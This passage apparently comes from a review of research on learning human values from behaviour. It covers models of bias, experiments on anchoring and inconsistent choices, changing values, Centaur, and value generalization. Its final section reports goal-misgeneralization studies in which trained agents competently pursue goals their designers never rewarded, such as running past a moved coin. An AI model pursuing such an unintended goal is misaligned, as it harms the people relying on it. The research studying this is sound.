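Evans and colleagues, who simulated walkers choosing between doughnuts and a vegetarian café, also compared their learner's inferences with those of human observers. They assumed that people are good at judging one another's preferences in simple, familiar settings.

In the first experiment, 120 subjects saw two trips on which the walker went efficiently to the café, followed by one on which the walker either ended up at the doughnut shop or took the long way round it. They gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the second, 71 subjects had no background information and wrote their own explanations. Many supposed that the walker had not known a nearer doughnut shop was open, or had been heading for a noodle shop that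 turned out to be closed. The three most plausible kinds of explanation were the same for the learner and the subjects, and temptation now ranked below false beliefs and plain preferences. This ranking makes sense because temptation explains the detour into the doughnut shop only if the walker likes the café more than doughnuts, but not so much more that she would have walked past the doughnut shop.

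The third experiment used the three trips on which the walker chooses doughnuts twice and the café once. Of 50 subjects, 54% thought that the walker preferred the café. The researchers compared this with the learner's probability of 0.59. The reported margin of error was 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly split. The two figures also measure different things, since if every subject had been 59% sure that the walker preferred the café, all of them would have chosen that answer.

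Agreement with observers suggests that the learner shares their normative assumptions, but both could still be wrong about the walker. Evans and colleagues named finding a better standard as a priority.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, explain people's failures differently. Planning takes effort, so people plan a little way ahead, act, and then plan again. In one of their games, an agent moves through a maze of locked doors towards one of three gems, and each key works only once. In one run, the agent wants the blue gem and uses its first key on a door that brings it closer, when it should have collected two other keys. After that, it can no longer reach the gem.

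Their learner uses a method called inverse plan search. It keeps a collection of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan for reaching it. The plan's length depends on how much the imagined agent searched before it gave up and acted. As the real agent moves, the learner drops guesses that no longer fit and extends the remaining plans only when they run out. On the failed run, it rules out the red gem when the agent walks past the door to it, and settles on the blue one when the agent wastes the key.

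A learner that assumes noisy rationality treats each move as partly random, so it gives a substantial probability to an agent undoing what it has just done. When an agent turned back to fetch a key for the blue gem, this learner kept rating the yellow one as the more likely goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to guess the goal at intervals during ten runs, six of which were inefficient or failed. Inverse plan search had a correlation of 0.89 with their average guesses, compared with 0.51 for the noisily rational learner.

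They also tested the method on runs by five real players. Three-quarters of the way through a run, the learner's top guess was right 79% of the time in the maze, which had three possible goals, and 73% of the time in a game of building words from lettered blocks, which had five. For simulated players who planned exactly as the learner assumed, it was right 73% of the time in the maze and 87% in the block game. Accuracy in the block game fell to 43% when simulated players used a cruder way of judging how far they were from the goal.

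These are good results for a learner that has to allow for mistakes, but the researchers gave it the complete list of goals in advance, and no list had more than 20. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people pursue endlessly many goals, most of which are steps towards others.

### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn a person's biases from behaviour instead of choosing them in advance. They represented the planner by a neural network that takes in a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Its layers are modelled on the standard step-by-step calculation of the best policy. The researchers could fit either the network or the rewards to the person's behaviour while holding the other fixed.

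Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that this cannot work without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and then tried two alternative additions:

- The learner knows the person's rewards on some tasks. It trains the planner on those, freezes it, and infers the rewards on the remaining tasks.
- The person is close to optimal. The learner first trains the planner to imitate a perfect one, and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour.

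The tests used random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. The twelve simulated people were a perfect planner, two hyperbolic discounters (one who foresaw temptation and one who did not), one who saw only nearby rewards, one who underestimated the risk of slipping, one who overestimated it, and a noisy version of each of these six. Every learner received 8,000 demonstrations. Its score was the share of the maximum possible reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the rewards the learner had inferred.

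| Simulated person | Network assumes perfect choice | Network assumes noisy rationality | Network learns planner, some rewards known | Network learns planner, starting near optimal | Exact calculation, assumes near-perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |
| Perfect planner | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% | 98.1% |
| Discounter who does not foresee temptation | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% | 96.1% |
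| The same discounter, with noise | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Underestimates slipping, with noise | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% | 8.7% |

On average, both ways of learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions. But the network planned imprecisely, which lowered the scores considerably. Replacing it with an exact calculation raised the score for the perfect planner to 98.1%. The score also rose for the biased people without noise, even though the exact calculation did not match how they planned. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using a network was much larger than the gain from learning the bias.

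The table supports that conclusion for people who do not act at random. The exact calculation did badly for most of the noisy ones, and its overall average is lower than either learned planner's. An exact calculation that allowed for more noise might well do better. The task was also easy to score well on, because anyone who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is. A system can then score well by going there and staying, even if it has the other six squares wrong.

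In an experiment reported in the paper's appendix, the researchers dropped both additional assumptions and trained the planner and the rewards together from scratch. The learner collected only 2.6% of the possible reward, but it was the best at predicting behaviour. On new grids with the walls moved, it predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal and 26% for the exact calculation, which had collected 98% of the reward. (Several moves are often equally good, so even a learner with the right rewards will often predict the wrong one.) These results are experimental evidence for Christiano's warning that accurate prediction does not reveal what people want.

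In an interview about the paper with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Shah said the rewards learned from scratch were basically arbitrary, and that pursuing arbitrary rewards earns roughly nothing because good and bad squares were about equally common. He also said he could not formally state the assumption that a person plans in "the same" way in different environments. In practice, it meant using a single network, because networks tend to learn simple rules. The paper calls the assumption very strong, since people probably have different rules of thumb for different tasks.

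Knowing someone's rewards on some tasks sounds just as demanding. Filan suggested that experimenters could pay people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so a person who maximises expected utility values them exactly twice as much as one. This works only for people who treat probabilities correctly, and misjudging probabilities is one of the biases the learner is supposed to find.

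By the time of the interview, Shah had become more sympathetic to noisy rationality as a default, because it gives every action some probability and gives better actions a higher probability. He still expected it to treat systematic mistakes as preferences.

### When biased behaviour reveals more

Shah and colleagues measured what a learner gains when it has to learn the bias with an imperfect neural network. Chan and colleagues used exact calculations to measure how much a learner can gain from a correct model of the bias, and found that a biased person's values can be easier to infer than a rational person's.

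For example, suppose that easing off is worth either 1 or 3 more to a driver than holding speed. A perfectly rational driver eases off every time in both cases, so a learner can't tell from his behaviour which is true. A noisily rational driver with β = 1 eases off 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so a learner that knows β can tell them apart. Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments, with as many possible reward functions as one likes, a learner can identify the true function from a complete account of a noisily rational person's behaviour but can learn nothing about it from a complete account of a rational person's.

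To study other biases systematically, they started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of a state s for a rational agent:

V(s) = the highest, over all available actions, of the expected value of [r + γV(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward and s′ is the state that follows. Changing different parts of the equation produces different biases. Replacing "the highest" with a noisy choice gives noisy rationality. Distorting the probabilities behind "expected" gives optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control. Transforming r gives loss aversion, and lowering γ gives short-sightedness. Changing how r is combined with future value gives a person who cares only about the most intense moment of an experience.

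The researchers simulated each bias at many strengths in 20 small random environments, with 64 possible reward functions. For every bias except loss aversion, a learner that knew the bias could infer the reward better from a person with the most informative strength of that bias than from a rational person. Many other strengths, particularly the extreme ones, made the inference worse.

They found the same effect in a simulated driving task with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, so the learner's probability for the true function stayed at its initial value of about 25%. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Observing these drivers raised the learner's probability for the true function to about 50%.

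The benefit depends on having the right model. A learner that assumed noisy rationality when the person had some other bias could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guesses. For example, a short-sighted walker takes a small reward nearby because she has not noticed a larger one further off, and the learner concludes that the small reward is nearly as good. A learner that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another still made better inferences than one that assumed noisy rationality. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to behave short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. That might help with parking a car, but such training is hard to imagine for the decisions that ambitious value learning is about.

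### Memory, attention and learning

Work since 2025 has modelled particular limits on how people think. *More Than Irrational* (2025) treats apparently irrational behaviour as the reasonable conduct of someone with a limited memory, which is the kind of model that the case of the forgotten passwords lacked. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) estimates what a driver tends to attend to from how the driver acts. A driver who passes too close to a cyclist may not care about cyclists or may not have noticed this one. Banerjee and colleagues tested their method on artificial drivers in traffic scenes from Waymo's collection of real road data. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) looks for environments in which people with different limits would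 behave differently. If people who plan two steps ahead and people who plan five take the same route through a maze, watching them in that maze cannot show how far ahead they plan.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a film viewer trying different genres, and prove what an observer can infer from her choices. If her average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero, an observer who always predicts that her latest choice is her favourite will do almost as well as she does. For example, when she faces the same choice repeatedly and loses at most 20 points in total, the observer loses at most 21. But no method is then guaranteed to recover how much she likes each genre, because if she settles on thrillers, her choices give little information about the rest. If she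 instead settles into noisy rationality with a known β, the frequencies of her choices do reveal the values. This agrees with Chan and colleagues' finding that noise can be informative.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether an observer who sees only someone's choices can tell that she is biased. A diner might learn about restaurants by eating in them, but remember half of her bad meals as good, along with all of the good ones. A restaurant that is good 60% of the time would then seem good 80% of the time, and one that is good 20% of the time would seem good 60% of the time. An unbiased diner with the same starting beliefs, in a town where the restaurants are in fact good 80% and 60% of the time, would make the same choices with the same probabilities, however long she was observed. An observer who doesn't know how good the meals were therefore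 can't tell from the choices which of the two diners made them.

Under confirmation bias, by contrast, the diner is more likely to overlook a bad meal if she expected a good one. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can detect this bias by interfering to make one restaurant serve her several bad meals in a row. An unbiased diner loses confidence in the restaurant and goes elsewhere, while a biased one who was confident enough at the start keeps going back. A finite run of bad meals is enough for any desired accuracy. The test can't distinguish an unbiased diner from one whose only bias is to miss some of the good meals, because both recognize bad meals equally well. It is not known whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without interfering.

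### Who decides what is a bias

In each of these simulations, the experimenter has labelled one part of a program as the person's reward and another as her bias. In the made-up version of Alice's program, R is 2.5 and the discounting is a defect in how she pursues it. Another programmer could make the same discounting part of her values. This second Alice cares fully about the present day, half as much about the next and a third as much about the one after, and she plans without error. Both programs produce the same behaviour over the nine days. A system that got Alice to start the paper early would help the first Alice but override the second, who was doing what she wanted each day.

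The program that simulates Alice has a label showing which of the two she is, but a real procrastinator doesn't come with one. The interventions that Biechy and colleagues propose face the same difficulty outside their model, because in the model a diner can want only a good meal. A real diner who keeps returning to a failing restaurant may have confirmation bias, or she may be fond of the owner.

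## Studies of real people's choices and judgements

Experimenters choose a simulated person's values, but real people may have no settled values. Even if they do, a learner has to model the errors that make their behaviour depart from those values. Psychologists and economists have gathered evidence on both problems for half a century, mostly by offering volunteers small purchases and gambles.

### Prices that follow a random number

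Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products with an average shop price of about $70. Each student first said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then named the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, depending on a random draw.

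Students with high digits offered far more than students with low ones:

| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth of digits | Average offer, highest fifth of digits |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Ordinary wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

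Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than the trackball and the rare wine more than the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues explain the combination by supposing that people start with only a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would accept anything from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one, and her digits are 25. Her ranges don't settle whether to buy at $25, but she has to answer, and she says yes to the ordinary bottle. To be consistent, she must then say yes to the rare bottle too, and her later prices for both will be above $25. Her choices are consistent because she remembers the first one, but that one could easily have gone the other way.

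A value learner that observed this student would find orderly preferences and no sign that the anchor had affected them. It would also get the relative values of the goods roughly right, since students in both groups offered about twice as much for the keyboard as for the ordinary wine. The same digits anchored all six prices, though, so this stability is less impressive than it looks. And the system's decision about whether to spend $40 of her money on the keyboard would depend on her social security number.

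To rule out the possibility that the students simply didn't know what the products were worth, the researchers had 132 people listen to a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds and then say how little they would accept to hear it again for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Before naming any price, some of them considered a hypothetical payment of 10 cents and others one of 50 cents. The first group then asked for an average of 40 cents and the second for 60, although everyone had just heard the sound. The difference persisted even after they heard it repeatedly. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, the same three researchers report that people sometimes cannot tell whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it.

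Other researchers have found weaker effects from anchors. In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) gave 316 people a bottle of wine and had them roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price. Each person said whether they would sell at that price, then named the lowest price they would accept. Those with the highest fifth of rolls asked for only 7% more than those with the lowest fifth, a difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers suggest that this is because people know roughly what they think of a bottle of wine, and because someone who has just rolled a die can't mistake the result for a hint about the wine's price.

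A post on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, defends the original work against a replication in which the anchor moved the price of the noise by fewer cents. The length of the noise also had a smaller effect in the replication, so the anchor's effect relative to the effect of length was about the same. The post adds that selective reporting is unlikely to explain the original results, and that one of the blog's authors repeats the product experiment with his own students every year.

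Anchoring therefore looks real but far from universal. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) reports that most researchers think people construct their preferences when they are new to a kind of choice. If that is right, a learner can probably rely on someone's choice of breakfast, but it has less reason to rely on their first answer about how much of their income they would give up for a longer life. An ambitious learner needs answers to unfamiliar questions like that one.

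### Choices that contradict each other

Anchors moved prices but mostly left the order of the goods unchanged. Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, found that the order could change too, depending on whether people chose between options or priced them. They offered people pairs of bets in which one was more likely to win and the other paid more. An example would be a 90% chance of $5 against a 20% chance of $25. People who chose the likelier bet often put a higher price on the other one when they valued the two separately. The proposed explanation is that people start from the amount to be won when they set a price but not when they choose. A learner would therefore infer opposite orderings from these people's choices and their prices.

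One can call such reversals mistakes and hope that people would correct them on reflection. Slovic and Tversky tested this hope in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). The axiom in question is the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage made part of his theory of rational choice. It requires people to ignore any outcome that will be the same whichever option they take. Here is an example with 100 lottery tickets and made-up prizes:

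| | Tickets 1–20 | Tickets 21–25 | Tickets 26–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe option | €10 | €10 | €10 |
| First choice, risky option | €15 | €0 | €10 |
| Second choice, safe option | €10 | €10 | €0 |
| Second choice, risky option | €15 | €0 | €0 |

Within each choice, tickets 26 to 100 pay the same either way. Without them the two choices are identical, so someone who follows the principle takes the safe option both times or the risky option both times. Many people instead take the certain €10 in the first choice and the risky option in the second, and the economist Maurice Allais thought them quite reasonable. No utility function over sums of money allows this. In both choices, the safe option's advantage in expected utility is

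0.25 × u(€10) − 0.20 × u(€15) − 0.05 × u(€0)

and a single quantity can't be positive in one choice and negative in the other.

Slovic and Tversky had 29 people make hypothetical choices of this kind, read an argument against their choices, and choose again. Violating the principle remained the most common pattern. When 147 volunteers at the University of Osnabrück later went through a similar procedure for real money, about 41% violated the principle before reading the arguments and about 41% did so afterwards.

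The Osnabrück figures also test noisy rationality. Since the safe option has the same advantage in both choices, a noisily rational person takes it with the same probability p each time. The chance of choosing safe and then risky is p(1 − p), the same as the chance of choosing risky and then safe, so random slips should produce equal numbers of each pattern. Before people considered the arguments, the two patterns were about equally common, which is consistent with noise. Afterwards, the difference was systematic, with 50 people following the pattern that Allais defended and 11 following its opposite.

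The study's design explains some of this. Volunteers who had respected the principle read only the case against it, and 31 of the 50 came from that group. But 32 of the 60 people who had violated the principle switched to respecting it after reading the case for it.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, got a result more favourable to Savage by asking people first which general rules they wanted their choices to follow. Of their subjects, 83% chose the sure-thing principle, and three-quarters of these then broke it. When they saw the conflict, 34% changed their choices and 16% gave up the rule. A designer might reasonably assume that people's values are whatever they endorse after reflection, but these experiments suggest that the designer would also have to decide whether people should reflect on the general rule or the particular case, and which arguments they should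 hear.

### Values that change over a lifetime

People's values appear to change much more over a lifetime than in the experiments above, which last an hour or so. Nora Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, describes three ways this happens. A person may replace a value, as when a meat-eater comes to think that animals matter morally and becomes a vegetarian. She may add one, as when someone who prizes courage comes to prize compassion too. She may also refine one, as when her idea of honesty grows from not telling lies to not misleading people by any means.

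Ammann counts these as real changes only if they could have gone differently. She uses the example of a child who hates all violence to answer the possible objection that the adult's values were already latent in the child. He may grow up to be a pacifist, or he may decide that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep the peace. If his experiences determine which of these happens, his attitudes as a child did not settle his values as an adult.

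She adds two accounts from philosophy. L. A. Paul argues that experiences such as becoming a parent can change people's values in ways they could not have foreseen. Agnes Callard describes people who set out to acquire a value they don't yet have, such as someone who wants to learn to love fine food but has only a vague sense of what is good about it.

The main objection is that only shallow values change. If I value a yellow box because I think there are chocolates in it, I lose interest in the box when I learn that it is empty, but I like chocolate as much as before. Likewise, a man who comes to love poetry may have wanted pleasure all along and found a new source of it. A commenter on Ammann's essay proposes polling people at various ages to settle whether values change. But both sides expect people's answers to change, so the polls would not show whether something deeper had stayed the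 same.

A learner needs to know which account is right. If the man only ever wanted pleasure, his whole life is evidence about one fixed set of values. If he has acquired a new value, the learner has to decide whether to serve his earlier values or his later ones, and its help will influence what he comes to value next.

### Whether there is a utility function to find

Some people conclude from these studies that humans have no true utility function. Shah replies under *What is ambitious value learning?* that a ranking of possible courses of action is enough, which is a good answer to the objection that people are inconsistent. People who contradict themselves about bets cannot be maximising a fixed function, but a function might still describe what would be best for them. Shah's utility functions can also depend on the whole history of events, so they can accommodate the choices people make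 in the Allais paradox. Winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed €10 can count as worse than winning nothing without having had that option.

However, the reply does not settle which ranking is the person's own, and the anchoring results make this hard to determine. A student with high digits may rank the keyboard above $40, but with low digits she might have ranked it below. Both rankings are consistent, and neither is obviously hers. In the same discussion, Shah accepted that he was assuming there is a best way to make such judgements, though he did not think it had to be independent of people's own judgement.

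He also accepted that someone who hears one convincing moral argument could end up with different life goals from someone who hears another. A reader hoped the damage would be limited. He thought that if nobody was trying to steer him, the order in which he met new arguments would rarely turn something he now considers very important into something that doesn't matter at all. That hope is plausible, and the experiments with wine and lotteries provide little evidence for or against it, because they didn't test anyone's deepest commitments.

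The philosopher Ruth Chang questions whether a complete ranking exists even in principle. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose a woman cannot decide between a career in law and one in music. If the two were exactly equal, an extra $500 a year in law would settle the matter, but it usually doesn't. Chang calls such options *on a par*. A utility function cannot represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one of them is larger.

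The woman might instead be unsure which career is better. Someone who is very unsure will not be swayed by $500 either, so we can't tell from her hesitation which explanation is right. If Chang is right, though, no further evidence would settle the choice. In later work, Chang argues that people can commit themselves to one of the options and so give themselves a new reason to choose it. If so, a system that tried to work out which career the woman preferred would be trying to infer a preference that only her decision could create. It would do better to rule out the careers that are plainly worse and leave the rest to her.

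Shah's position can hold even if there is a modest amount of parity. When several courses of action are unbeaten, a system can pick any of them without passing over a better one, but it may still have made a decision that the person should have made for herself.

### Changing the target

One response to such unstable preferences is to look for something that underlies them. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, objects that a preference, as economists define it, is only a record of what someone picks. He cites a game in which small children point at one of two trays and receive the treats from the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats, although they know they will then get the tray with two. A learner that treated these choices as preferences would infer that the children wanted fewer treats.

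Sotala proposes that values are concepts that people feel good or bad about because the brain has come to associate them with reward. Someone who has often enjoyed what money brings may come to value money for its own sake. Marklund and colleagues treat the confusion of means with ends as an error that a learner must avoid. On Sotala's account, human values arise from something much like that confusion, so a learner that removed every value formed that way might leave few.

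His proposal also applies to the smoker who says he wants to quit. Neuroscientists distinguish *wanting* something (craving it) from *liking* it, and can suppress either one without the other. If the smoker craves cigarettes but no longer enjoys them, evidence from his brain could favour the addiction reading even though his behaviour cannot. This depends on treating liking, rather than wanting, as evidence of what he values. Sotala does so because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture.

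In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose replacing preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, using concepts such as cruelty or courage that a single number cannot capture. Some of these values may have no common measure. They would therefore keep reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade everything off on one scale. A general assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, much as a doctor should meet the standards of medicine, and the people affected should negotiate those standards. Different AI systems would follow different standards, and none would have to maximise the preferences of humanity as a whole.

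This proposal avoids having to find one utility function for each person. Assistants and doctors already have norms for dealing with an ambivalent smoker, such as asking him what he wants, telling him the truth, and not buying him cigarettes without his knowledge. These norms help less when a system is supposed to have better judgement than the people who wrote them, and that prospect made the ambitious version attractive. The people who negotiate the standards are also subject to the effects found in the anchoring and lottery experiments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a broad critical review with a research agenda, and do not claim a decisive argument for any of its theses.

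### Testing noisy rationality on real people

The same paper is equally critical of noisy rationality, the usual model of human error. People respond to how a question is framed, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and misjudge very high and very low probabilities, and the model treats all of this as random. Adding known biases one at a time would leave out any that psychologists have missed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to start from *resource rationality*, the idea that people make sensible use of limited time and brainpower, and use it to restrict which errors a learner considers.

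Researchers who have tried noisy rationality on real people have found it crude but often usable. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) compared kinds of feedback, including demonstrations of a task and choices between two behaviours. Demonstrating a task well can be much harder than saying which of two attempts is better, so one value of β is unlikely to suit both. In simulations and a study with real users, the learner inferred rewards more accurately when the researchers estimated β from data for each kind of feedback. This helped even when people made systematic errors, which the model doesn't account for. Overestimating people's reliability made the inferred rewards much less accurate.

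*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) models errors that persist. Ordinary noisy-rationality models treat each error as independent of the last, so a cook's having taken the long way round the kitchen ten times doesn't raise the predicted chance of the cook doing it again. The paper's model applies the noise to the person's whole way of behaving, so a learner can pick up a habit within a single session. In tests with people playing a cooperative cooking game, it predicted their actions about as well as a model trained by imitation, with far less human data.

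In *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested a rule in which people comparing two short clips prefer the one that departs less from the best available behaviour. This rule fitted real judgements better than the usual assumption that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Under the rule, people can prefer a car that has driven sensibly towards its destination to one that happened to collect more reward on the way. This supports Marklund and colleagues' point that people comparing clips also care about what is likely to happen after the clips end.

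In these studies, the researchers usually set the goal themselves and told people what it was, which let them check the learner's answer.

### Ten thousand gambles

With enough data, researchers do not need a simple model of error. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices between roughly ten thousand pairs of gambles, the largest experiment on risky choice at the time. They trained neural networks to predict the choices, constraining some to follow a classic theory and leaving others unconstrained. The least constrained networks predicted best, partly because how people value a gamble depends on the alternative. The researchers then built a more interpretable model that predicts nearly as well and switches between two utility functions and two ways of weighting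 probabilities, depending on the problem.

Errors in this domain are therefore regular enough to model. But the model contains two utility functions, and the data provide no evidence that either represents what the person values.

Different accounts of what a person values can predict the same choices. Suppose a woman is indifferent between a certain €25 and a 50% chance of €100. She may judge the chance correctly but value extra money less the more she has. If the worth of money to her is its square root, the certain €25 is worth 5, and the gamble is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. Or she may value money at exactly its amount but square the probability, treating 50% as 25%. The certain sum is then worth 25, and the gamble 0.25 × 100 = 25. Every value in the second account is the square of the corresponding value in the first, so both accounts rank all gambles with a single prize in the same order.

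Suppose she takes a guaranteed €30 over the gamble. On the first account, she has chosen well, and a helpful system should leave her alone. On the second, she has undervalued a gamble worth €50, and the system should tell her so.

Gambles with several prizes can distinguish between these two formulas, which is one good reason to run a very large experiment. Even if the second formula fit her choices better, someone would still have to decide whether her treatment of probability was a mistake. Savage would have said it was, but Allais thought it reasonable to give certainty special weight, and many of the volunteers in Osnabrück chose as he recommended after reading his argument.

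### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, extended this approach from gambles to much of experimental psychology. They further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. They report that the resulting model, Centaur, outperformed existing cognitive models at predicting the choices of people who were not in its training data. It also generalised to experiments with new cover stories, altered structures or unfamiliar subject matter.

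Centaur has been tested on predicting people's choices in the two-step task, a well-known experiment. A person makes a first choice, which usually leads to one of two further choices but sometimes to the other, and then chooses again for a possible reward. Some people repeat a first choice that was followed by a reward, while others work out whether the reward came by the usual route or the less common one. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which proposes a framework for interpreting such performance, reports that Centaur's average prediction error on the task was 0.51, on a scale where guessing 50% each time scores 0.69. This means Centaur typically gave about a 60% probability to what the person did. When Centaur did the task itself, its choices showed the same mixture of the two strategies as people's choices do.

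*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects to calling Centaur a model of cognition. Centaur specifies no mechanism for how people make decisions, and the same training could fit data from any domain, including behaviour unrelated to humans. The paper argues that the project leads towards a unified model of behaviour rather than of cognition.

For value learning, the objection amounts to Christiano's point about the complete table of a person's behaviour. Centaur is an early, partial version of that table. It can predict that many people will use the simpler strategy in the two-step task, but it doesn't identify that strategy as a mistake.

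*LAPITHS* does treat people's reliance on the simpler strategy as a mistake, describing it as their "error profile". It can call this a mistake because everyone knows the goal of the task. The goal is also known in many of the Psych-101 experiments, where the instructions tell people to win points or money. These experiments might serve as the tasks with known rewards in Shah and colleagues' method, provided that people make the same kinds of mistakes when they choose a career as when they play for points.

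## Arguments and experiments on novel situations

A learner trained on games played for points would have to generalize to a very different kind of choice to help people choose careers. An ambitious learner would have to generalize much further, even to situations nobody has faced. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem. People care about far more than they can show through their actions, so an AI system has to predict the rest of their values from a limited sample.

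The problem would exist even if people never made mistakes, because correct judgements about familiar cases can be compatible with many different judgements about unfamiliar ones.

### Features that have always gone together

Suppose a learner has to work out how good people's situations are, and uses the model

value = a × smiling + b × contentment

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. In every case so far, people were either smiling and content, which had a value of 1, or neither, which had a value of 0. The data then require only that a + b = 1, and all of these weights fit perfectly:

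| a | b | Smiling and content | Smiling, not content | Content, not smiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If neither weight can be negative, smiling without contentment could be worth anything from 0 to 1. The first and last rows also rank the two new situations in opposite orders. A drug that fixed everyone's face in a smile would be excellent by the first row and nearly worthless by the last.

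More data of the same kind would not rule out any of the three rows. Real data would include some polite smiles, but perhaps not many. If one case in a thousand shows someone smiling without being content, and ratings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.5, the learner needs about 25 such cases to estimate a to within 0.1, and so about 25,000 observations. Collecting these is feasible for smiles, because everyone knows they can be insincere, but much harder when nobody has thought of the two features as separate.

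Some values have no effect on behaviour. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth points out in *The Pointers Problem* that people care about the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect. Suppose a woman's utility is x + w × y, where x is the happiness of people she can affect and y is the happiness of people she can't. Since none of her actions changes y, she behaves the same way whatever w is. But a powerful AI system could change y, and it would need to know w to decide whether to make the strangers happier if that would make her friends less happy.

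Theorems that recover a unique utility function from choices avoid this problem by assuming many more choices than anyone makes. In a follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Abram Demski gives the example of Savage's theorem, which requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world. With ten states and ten outcomes, there are ten billion assignments, and many are nonsensical, such as an umbrella that keeps its owner dry in sunshine and soaks her in the rain.

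### Machines that learn the wrong goal

Researchers have tested what happens when features that occurred together in training no longer do. These experiments studied goals that machines learn from a reward signal, rather than human values that machines infer from behaviour. Their advantage is that the designers know exactly what they rewarded.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new environment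 but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. This can do more damage than incompetence, because a capable agent can bring about bad outcomes that an incompetent one could not.

The same thing happened in mazes. An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner kept going there after the cheese had moved. Another, trained to reach a yellow line, later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, and the training was consistent with either.

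In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Keys were scarce in training, but when they became plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless. It had learned to treat keys as an end rather than a means, much as Marklund and colleagues describe.

There may not even be a single answer to which wrong goal an agent has. The CoinRun agent had one component that chose actions and another that estimated how promising each position was. The second gave its highest estimates to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. If the two components had agreed, the agent would have stopped at the wall, but it ran through all 114 times it got that far. The same rewards had trained one component to go right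 and the other to value being at the wall.

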